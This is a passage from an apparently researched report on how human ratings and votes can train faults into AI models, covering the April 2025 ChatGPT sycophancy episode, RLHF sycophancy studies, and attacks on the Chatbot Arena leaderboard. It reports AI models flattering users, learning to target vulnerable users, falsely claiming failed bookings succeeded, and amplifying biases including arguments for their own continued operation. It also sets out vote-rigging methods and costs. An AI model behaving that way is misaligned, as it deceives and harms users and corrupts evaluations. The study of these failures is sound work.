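The experiment's design limits what we can conclude. No group saw the answers without explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much trust the explanations added. Participants rated their trust instead of accepting or rejecting answers, so we cannot calculate a false positive rate to compare with those from the reading task. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than most users of a good model would see. The survey also warned people who left the page, and the researchers excluded nine who did so more than five times.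 This kept participants from asking a chatbot, but it also discouraged them from looking up citations, which a careful user should do.

Fan and colleagues propose that software should check every citation and figure in an explanation and mark those it cannot verify, but they did not test this. Such a check could have flagged the fabricated quotation about open-access journals. It would not have helped with the Belphins, because the model's quotations came from the story and the reader needed to know what the model had left out.

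## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and other cases of honest ratings rewarding a fault

The people who trusted wrong answers in that experiment were mistaken about facts. Ratings can also train a fault into a model when raters make no factual mistake but enjoy being told they are right. OpenAI believes this is part of why an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users.

### A release that passed most of its tests

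The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

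OpenAI's first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), described the withdrawn version as overly flattering or agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. On May 2 the company added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

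OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

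Employees called the new version HH. Four of them told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language.

The sources differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy had not come up explicitly in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI released the update because of good numbers from users, despite a bad impression from specialists, and later called this the wrong decision.

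Trial users may have liked a model that other people mocked within days because each of them judged replies to their own messages. Praise for your own idea is pleasant, and it looks empty only once you see the same praise given to a plan for a soggy cereal cafe. The people who complain online are also not a random sample of users. A larger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

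### What OpenAI established about the cause and what it suspected

OpenAI's update combined several modifications that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including changes to memory, fresher data and better use of user feedback. One of them was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI was less sure how these changes had produced the flattery. Its early assessment was that each may have contributed. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift larger. It had seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

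Three days earlier, OpenAI had said more firmly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The Times also reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI did not say in either of its accounts whether it had retrained the model without the thumbs reward, a test that would have shown how much of the flattery came from that reward.

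Changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6. Two new rewards, one of them based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, each give the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering reply 0.9. Training uses a weighted average of all three.

| Rewards in use | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
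| Main reward and one new reward with a weight of 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main reward and both new rewards, each with a weight of 20% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

A developer who tested the new rewards one at a time would find that the frank reply still won. With both rewards in place, the flattering reply wins, although nobody's opinion of either reply has changed. Han and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to say goodbye because goodbyes earned hearts. They suggest rewarding popularity only if an answer also scores well for helpfulness, but left this for future work. This condition would prevent flattery only if flattery lowered the helpfulness score.

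OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a launch over a behaviour problem even if user trials went well. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A sycophancy test is the most direct of these remedies because it doesn't depend on whether users like the answer. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction helps only if users eventually notice that the flattery has served them badly.

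The rollback restored a version of ChatGPT from late March that was still not frank. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it felt cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had better tests by then, but it still had a commercial reason to please its users.

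### How much flattery people reward

Experiments confirm that people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality on average than other responses. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

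People do not always rate more flattering answers higher. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. The ordinary chatbot had the highest average satisfaction, at 4.41, and the objective one scored 3.76. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people found answers warmest when they were supportive but kept some balance. Perceived warmth mostly fell once the answers became sycophantic, but it rose again for the most extreme flattery in conflicts about personal relationships.

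Raters therefore seem to reward mild flattery but punish it when it is blatant. This would fit the events of April 2025 if trial users saw a little flattery at a time and the public saw the worst examples. This pattern also means that a developer can't rely on raters to object before a model has become noticeably too agreeable.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Raters need only a slight preference for agreement to produce a very agreeable model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, so the model can either agree or correct the user. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer has the same reward and every correction has the same reward. Ideal training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

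odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × d)

Here d is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β is the weight training puts on reward relative to staying close to the original model.

Suppose the model agrees with 20% of false beliefs before training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives d = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

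| β | Share of false beliefs the model agrees with |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

A majority vote has a similar effect, turning a small individual tendency into a near-certain verdict. If raters instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, training with a β of 10 would reduce agreement from 20% to 3%.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models more often give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake or to answers that correct it. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an unjustified objection, generated 64 answers of each kind per question, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on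 the others. Training on ratings can therefore make a model less sycophantic on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Such raters may share the mistake in the prompt and reward an answer for repeating it. ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up are rating answers to their own prompts, while paid annotators usually judge answers to somebody else's.

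They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy, which is d, or 0.2 points, in the example above. But a developer needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, and training may teach the model to endorse the belief in ways the detector misses.

### A model that learned which users to manipulate

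Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery quickly because so many of them saw it. But a model could also learn to behave badly only towards the few users who reward that behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. It talked with users played by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

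In the simulations, users asked for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice on trying something risky, or an opinion on politics. In the booking task, the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error, which is the kind of hidden evidence that Lang and colleagues analysed. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the conversations about personal problems, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to drink, steal or gamble.

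At first, all users in these conversations rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made most of them reward good advice and left a minority whom the model could manipulate. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and treated nearly everyone else properly.

A simple count explains why. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 users approve only of honest advice and 20 approve only of encouragement.

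| What the model does | Approvals out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 980 |
| Encourages everyone | 20 |
| Encourages only the 20 | 1,000 |

If everyone voted on a single answer, honest advice would win by 980 to 20. But a chatbot answers each user separately, so the sensible majority does not protect the minority. The developer would see approval rise by two percentage points and have little reason to investigate.

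The model identified vulnerable users from a short profile that might describe someone as gullible or independent. When the researchers removed this clue and made the two groups differ only in their favourite colour, the model learned to use the colour. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to distinguish between them during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Half of the users were vulnerable in both variations.

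One of the two main remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing examples from standard safety datasets into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It also improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the manipulative model scored the same as the original, probably because the test questions did not resemble the conversations that triggered the behaviour.

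The other remedy was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions the researchers tried worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in this weather. The researchers had told the filter that users could not see errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but it still missed much of this steering. In the conversations about personal problems, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

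No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose the 2% figure, which is not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. The results show that a model can learn during training to identify and exploit vulnerable users if they exist and reward the wrong behaviour. Paid annotators are somewhat harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. The model can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

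### Better answers that carry a bias

Honest ratings can reward a fault even if raters dislike it. All this takes is for the fault to appear mostly in the better answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied a model whose good answers kept mentioning "AI", whatever the question. Its ratings might have looked like this:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Rater's reason |
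|---|---|---|
| Correct, mentions AI | Wrong, no mention | It was correct |
| Safe, mentions AI | Dangerous, no mention | It was safe |
| Clear, mentions AI | Confusing, no mention | It was clear |
| Correct, no mention | Wrong, no mention | It was correct |

Each choice is sensible, but the reward model never receives the last column. If it gives one point for quality, it predicts each of the four labels with 73% confidence. Adding a point for mentioning AI raises its confidence in the first three to 88%. This scoring fits the data better, so training favours it. A pair of equally good answers in which the rater preferred the one without "AI" would count against the extra point, but such pairs will be rare if the model writing the answers seldom produces good ones without the word.

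The researchers trained a model to give one of two kinds of answer, about equally often, when a prompt contained the words "can you". It would give either a helpful answer full of references to AI or an unhelpful and sometimes harmful answer without them. They collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rank them. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. To check whether people would choose similarly, they asked 20 workers on the website Prolific to pick the best and worst answers for 50 prompts each.

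| Which answer mentioned AI | GPT-4.1's labels | People's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

In pairs where only one answer mentioned AI, people preferred that answer 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 almost always did too. But when the answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels nevertheless gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of such comparisons.

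After training, practically all of the model's answers to a general set of prompts mentioned AI, up from 19.4%. In a milder procedure, the researchers left the model unchanged and used the reward model to choose the best of 16 answers, which raised the share from 20% to 60%. This procedure also amplified nine other biases, among them sexist claims, praise for Tesla and Coca-Cola, and arguments for the model's own continued operation. All of these main results are based on GPT-4.1's labels. The human labels confirm the pattern of preferences, but Hahm and colleagues did not train a model on them.

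The effect depended on whether biased answers were better than the others. Even when they were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised the bias from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two were about equally good, the bias did not grow. Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Four publicly available reward models scored answers without "AI" higher when quality was equal, but they still selected more answers with "AI" because those were the best available.

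### What the defences cost in quality

Hahm and colleagues tested three kinds of reward model that other researchers had designed to resist misleading patterns. InfoRM is meant to discard information that doesn't help predict the label. WARM averages several reward models. RRM adds training pairs in which the losing answer is a good answer to a different question, so that irrelevant features appear in both winning and losing answers. The table shows the results of full training. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the trained model's answer beat the original model's, counting ties as half a win, so 50% means no improvement.

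| Reward model | Highest share of answers mentioning AI | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

WARM greatly improved the answers but did nothing to stop the bias. Averaging reward models cannot cancel an error that all of them learned from the same labels, just as adding raters cannot cancel a mistake they share. InfoRM and RRM limited the bias somewhat but lost more than half of the improvement in quality.

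Repeating the whole process with fresh ratings had a similar drawback. The bias spread as before in the early rounds. Soon both answers in most new pairs mentioned AI, so the labels carried less information about the word, and by the fifth round the word was spreading much more slowly. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

The experiment makes this trade-off look more inevitable than it is. The researchers had trained the model to give bad answers when it left out "AI", so there was no easy way to drop the word and keep the quality. A developer could add good answers without the bias to the comparisons, written by people or another model. The researchers did not test this, but it would weaken the link between bias and quality that the effect depends on.

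To do this, a developer has to know which feature to look for. Hahm and colleagues tried to detect affected prompts automatically by checking whether a model's answers to the same prompt fell into two distinct groups with different rewards. Only 44% of the prompts their method flagged contained the trigger.

They consider it an open question whether such a link arises in ordinary training. OpenAI has since described a similar case in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), in which a reward for the playful style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality taught its models to talk about goblins. The company reports that the reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, and that the habit spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI does not say that the reward came from human ratings, so the case supports the mechanism but provides little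 evidence about raters.

Mentions of goblins are easy to spot, but OpenAI still took months to find their cause. The company noticed them in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, and retired the Nerdy personality the following March. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins too.

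## Vote manipulation on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

As far as anyone knows, the users who rewarded ChatGPT's flattery rated it honestly. A public leaderboard can also attract dishonest votes, because anyone can take part and some people profit from the result. The best-known leaderboard for language models opened as Chatbot Arena in April 2023 and later became LMArena. Its present name, Arena, was announced in January 2026.

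Companies use a high rank to market their models, and outsiders bet money on the rankings. Kalshi and Polymarket take bets on who will lead Arena's text ranking on December 31, 2026, according to DeFi Rate. An earlier Polymarket bet, on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026, drew $1.81 million in trades, according to the data site Struct.

### How votes become ratings

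Arena's visitors vote on pairs of unnamed models, and they can also declare a tie. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, describe the two methods that the site has used to turn these votes into ratings. It began with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, which change after every vote:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

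The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating change. A win over a much stronger model earns more points than a win over a weak one. Chatbot Arena later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits the ratings of all models to all votes at once, so the order of the votes no longer matters.

Both methods predict the chance that model A beats model B from their ratings, R_A and R_B:

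P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the formula from the first section on a different scale, with one point there equal to about 174 points here. In August 2026, the text leaderboard covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to Iran's Mehr News (*رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*). Claude Fable 5 was first with a rating of 1508, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 18th with 1482. For this 26-point gap, the formula gives the leader an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 0.861), or only about 54%.

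When ratings are this close, a few votes can change a rank. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM searched an older set of 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones. Removing two of them changed which model ranked first. In both votes, a leading version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and an AI judge rated both results as unlike what most users would choose.

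Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three of the same votes or adding nine would also change first place. Changing a similar number of votes at random hardly affected the overall ranking, so an attacker would need to choose the votes carefully. When they counted one model as overtaking another only if their confidence intervals (the ranges of ratings that fit the votes reasonably well) no longer overlapped, overtaking took 13 times as many changes on average. Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, and readers who look at it are harder to mislead than those who look only at the rank.

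### How a vote moves a model that nobody voted on

An attacker can change a model's rank without voting on it. Suppose models A and B have been compared 100 times and each won 50. B and C have also been compared 100 times, and C won 51. A and C have never been compared.

C has beaten B 51 times and lost 49 times, which puts it 7 points ahead of B. A has the same rating as B, so it is also 7 points behind C. Now three people vote for B over C, which makes the score 52 to 51 in B's favour. B moves 3 points ahead of C, and A moves with it, because the record still shows that A and B are equally good. A has overtaken C although nobody has cast a new vote on A.

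On the real leaderboard, each model has been paired with many others, so a single vote has a much smaller effect. The same principle applies, and when votes are honest, it is useful because it lets the site compare models that have rarely been paired.

### Two simulated attacks

Because the models are unnamed, an attacker first has to work out which one wrote an answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that a simple program can do this by comparing the models' choice of words. In tests on 22 models, it identified a given model with more than 95% accuracy when the researchers used suitable prompts. Three of Arena's founders co-wrote the paper.

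The researchers then added false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes, without touching the live site. They assumed that the attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be present. Most questions produced no vote, because the site chose from well over a hundred models:

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
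| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues estimate that manipulating the leaderboard takes roughly a thousand votes, but moving a top-five model by one place took anywhere from 163 to 3,125. The fifth-place model had 47,703 votes, so the 322 false votes were less than 1% of its total. Overturning a simple majority of raters who are right 60% of the time takes a far larger share, more than a sixth of all voters.

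Min and colleagues used about 1.7 million past votes, covering 129 models, to study an attacker who votes on every pair, including pairs without the target model. When the attacker knew the models' names, 20,000 false votes raised the target by about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included it. The target rose five or six places even when it never appeared in the pairs the attacker voted on.

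Min and colleagues write that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank. This is plausible where ratings are close, but a gain of ten places for 20,000 votes averages 2,000 votes per place. Their attacker votes on nearly every question, so these figures are best compared with the right-hand column of the table. In a more realistic test, with 25 models whose names the attacker had to guess, the average gain was three to five places.

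### What each defence adds to the cost

Both simulations left out the protections on the live site. Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × cost per action + cost of learning to recognise the model

The number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of actions (questions or votes) divided by the site's limit per account, rounded up. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays only for learning to recognise the model, which the researchers estimate costs $440.

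Moving from fifth to fourth place, for example, took 18,000 questions. In the table below, the $2.20 price for a new prompt comes from Huang and colleagues, and the other prices and the limit are made up for illustration.

| Defence | Effect on the attacker | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Login, at $1 per account | One account is still enough | $1 |
| Login and a limit of 100 questions per account | Needs 180 accounts | $180 |
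| CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated programs), at $0.002 per question | Pays for 18,000 solutions | $36 |
| No repeated prompts, at $2.20 per question | Has to prepare 18,000 prompts | $39,600 |

Requiring a login works best with a limit on votes per account. Without the limit, one account can cast any number of votes, and if new accounts are free, a manipulator can get around the limit by opening more. A site can make accounts more expensive by requiring a phone number, which most honest users already have. But people may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous, which would change what the leaderboard measures. Registration was still optional in early 2026, according to *Arena (AI platform)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

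Refusing repeated prompts looks like by far the strongest defence, but an attack would cost the full $39,600 only if the attacker had to learn how each model answers every new prompt. Min and colleagues trained a program that identified the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts it had not seen. An attacker with such a program would pay much less, although the program would make more mistakes than one trained on a fixed set of prompts.

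Arena uses a milder version of this defence. Since July 2025 it has limited how many votes it keeps for each of the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes.

Another defence is to detect unusual voters. Honest users tend to prefer the stronger models, so a site can calculate how likely a typical user would be to cast a given account's votes. An account that votes at random whenever the model it is promoting is absent soon stands out. Huang and colleagues found that an attacker could evade this test by following the public ranking in those cases. They suggest publishing slightly altered ratings so that anyone who copies them can be detected, but larger alterations mislead honest readers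 more.

Min and colleagues tested the detection method against their own attack. It worked well until about a fifth of the attacker's votes were ordinary ones. It then caught only 20% of cases, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. A different attack that relied only on public ratings was hard to detect from the start. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but an attacker who varied their votes more could avoid that check.

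They also tried ignoring any vote against a model with a predicted chance of winning above 70%. This cut the gain from about ten places to six or seven. But it also discards honest votes, because voters sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer. If A beats B in 75% of honest votes and the site discards the other 25%, all the remaining votes favour A. It would also be hard for an underrated model to rise, because the site would discard the wins that could correct its rating.

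No combination of these measures would stop an attacker who could pay enough real people to vote. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to make attacks more expensive. Even $39,600 might do little to deter a company that could gain millions from a better rank, though the risk of exposure might discourage it.

### Long answers, attractive formatting and Llama 4

Honest voters tend to favor long, attractively formatted answers, so a company can also raise its model's rank by adding headings and lists without making the answers more correct.

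Arena can correct for this by adding a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. The predicted result then depends on

R_A − R_B + s × (style of A − style of B)

The number s measures how much a style feature, such as length, helps an answer win across all votes. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are longer. If that extra length would win 57% of votes between otherwise equal models, it is worth 49 points. The corrected lead is then 21 points, so A would win about 53% of the time if both models wrote answers of the same length.

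This correction only covers measured features. It can also overcorrect, because longer answers sometimes contain more useful information. Arena turned it off for its search leaderboard in August 2025 after noticing that style had different effects there. The December bets on Kalshi and Polymarket use the text ranking without the correction, which gives models with an attractive style an advantage.

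Correcting for style does not protect against false votes. When Min and colleagues attacked a length-adjusted version of the leaderboard, the models they promoted still rose about four places on average, and one rose more than it had on the ordinary leaderboard.

Arena has used the same method for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias before it began counting the votes in May.

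The best-known case of a model built to please voters came in April 2025, when an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, different from the one released to the public, reached second place. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to optimise for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, added the public version to the site and changed its rules.

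The company Surge AI gives an example of the experimental model's style. When asked what time it was, the model avoided answering and replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis. Surge also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One of the votes was for an answer that made up a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells data labelling, so it has an interest in criticising free votes. Its disagreement also does not prove that the voters were wrong, since some of Arena's questions are about taste and a vote can be a tie. The Llama case is better evidence, because LMArena itself confirmed that Meta had customised the model for human preference.

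### Testing many versions and releasing the best

A company can also test several versions of a model in private and release the one with the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that only a handful of companies did this and that it distorted the ranking. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. According to Cohere, whose researchers led the study, the data included 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers, made between January 2024 and April 2025. Cohere has an interest in the outcome because its own models are on the leaderboard.

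Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all versions of a model are equally good. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating is typically off by about 11 points by chance. If a company tests ten identical versions and picks the highest score, that score will be about 17 points too high on average. With 27 versions, it will be about 22 points too high, which is most of the gap between first and 18th place in August 2026.

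In practice the versions differ, so the company may also find one that voters really prefer. That version may be better, or it may just suit the tastes of Arena's voters, as the experimental Llama 4 did. More votes will reduce the error due to chance, but not an advantage based on those tastes.

The operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, so a company cannot simply report its highest score from testing. According to The Decoder, they also disputed that testing several versions automatically gives a company an advantage. Willison objected that this missed the main point, because a company could still submit dozens of models, release the best and quietly withdraw the others.

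LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the bias from selection vanishes quickly as new votes come in. This is true of the error due to chance. If a model had 1,000 votes before release and received another 2,000 afterwards, an initial error of 17 points would shrink to about 6. But until then, its developer could advertise the inflated score. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at the same time, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

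The operators can also change the ranking by retiring a model. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the older set of 57,477 votes, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it. This changed the rank of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. The votes between the remaining models stayed the same, but the removed votes had provided indirect evidence of how those models compared.

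### Rules and known cases in late 2026

Under its policy of April 30, 2026, Arena still lets companies test several versions privately and withdraw them, and it states that all providers may do so. If a company tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes, but it does not specify how many are enough. The label, in use since September 2025, warns readers about chance error but does not show how many versions the company tried.

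The rules now address cases like Llama 4 more directly. A company that wants a model ranked shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

No organised vote rigging on Arena had been publicly confirmed by late 2026. In January 2025 the operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, and Arena's changelog, which runs to October 26, 2026, lists none. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual patterns, but it described these votes as arbitrary and did not accuse anyone of trying to promote a model. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the attacks that worked best in the simulations were hard to distinguish from ordinary voting.

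Arena has also begun to rely less on preference votes. According to Mehr News, in 2026 it added a factuality measure to its text and search rankings that checks the claims in an answer. A separate leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June, uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent produces or have to correct its work. False preference votes cannot directly change these measures, although a company could train a model to score well on them.

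## Paid crowd labelling with careless, automated or hostile raters

Arena accepts votes from anyone, while a developer who pays for labels can choose the raters, test them and dismiss them. But raters paid a few cents per item earn more by working faster, and choosing at random is faster than reading two long answers. Some raters now hand the task to a chatbot, and a few may want to influence the result.

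### From recruitment to a final label

Developers usually begin a labelling job by screening people by language, qualifications or their record on earlier jobs. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) shows that weak screening can raise costs. Crowd workers judged whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several, and the researchers paid all 41 workers but had to disregard 23 of them. This raised the cost from $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable ones. Students hired locally cost $68.75 and were more accurate than crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English.

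Once people start work, the developer can mix in test questions that have gold labels but look like the other items. Suppose each question has two options, careless workers guess, and honest workers are right 80% of the time.

| Pass mark | Guessers who pass | Honest raters who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 5% | 68% |
| 20 out of 30 | 5% | 97% |

A screening test of 10 questions with known answers excludes most guessers, but also almost a third of the honest raters. Using 30 questions works much better, but someone must establish 30 gold labels, and the developer pays every worker for answers it already has.

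Several people then label each item, and an aggregation rule combines their answers. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Snow and colleagues showed in 2008 that combined labels from non-experts could match expert labels in quality on language tasks. That finding helped make crowdsourcing a standard way of building datasets.

Preference labels are harder to check, because two careful people can disagree without either being wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that this makes the usual method, comparing annotators with an expert, inefficient. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two careful people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone who flips a coin agrees with anybody 50% of the time. It takes more than 150 comparisons for that eight-point gap to reach twice the typical chance error.

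Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves. In their model, an annotator takes care over some share q of the items and flips a coin for the rest. If people with settled opinions see the same pair twice, then

P(same answer twice) = (1 + q²) / 2

This gives 100% for someone who is always careful, 82% for someone who is careful 80% of the time, and 50% for someone who always flips a coin. The check detects carelessness but not hostility, because a person who always picks the worse answer is perfectly consistent.

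The developer can also tie pay to such checks. Liu and colleagues compared a fixed bonus for reaching a quality threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. Under either contract, the developer does somewhat worse than if it could observe quality directly. Checking four times as many items cuts this loss to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with the fixed bonus. In their model, no contract makes the loss shrink faster than proportional pay does. The model covers workers who want to save effort, so its results may not apply to workers whom an outside party pays to vote a certain way.

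### Workers who hand the task to an AI

A worker who consults a good chatbot will pass most test questions. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues repeated an earlier summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same group later found that up to 24% still did so after being asked not to. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

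In a pilot study on Prolific, another recruitment website, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that someone used AI, but some answers were clearly written by AI, such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". A preference label is only a click, so developers have no odd phrasing to notice.

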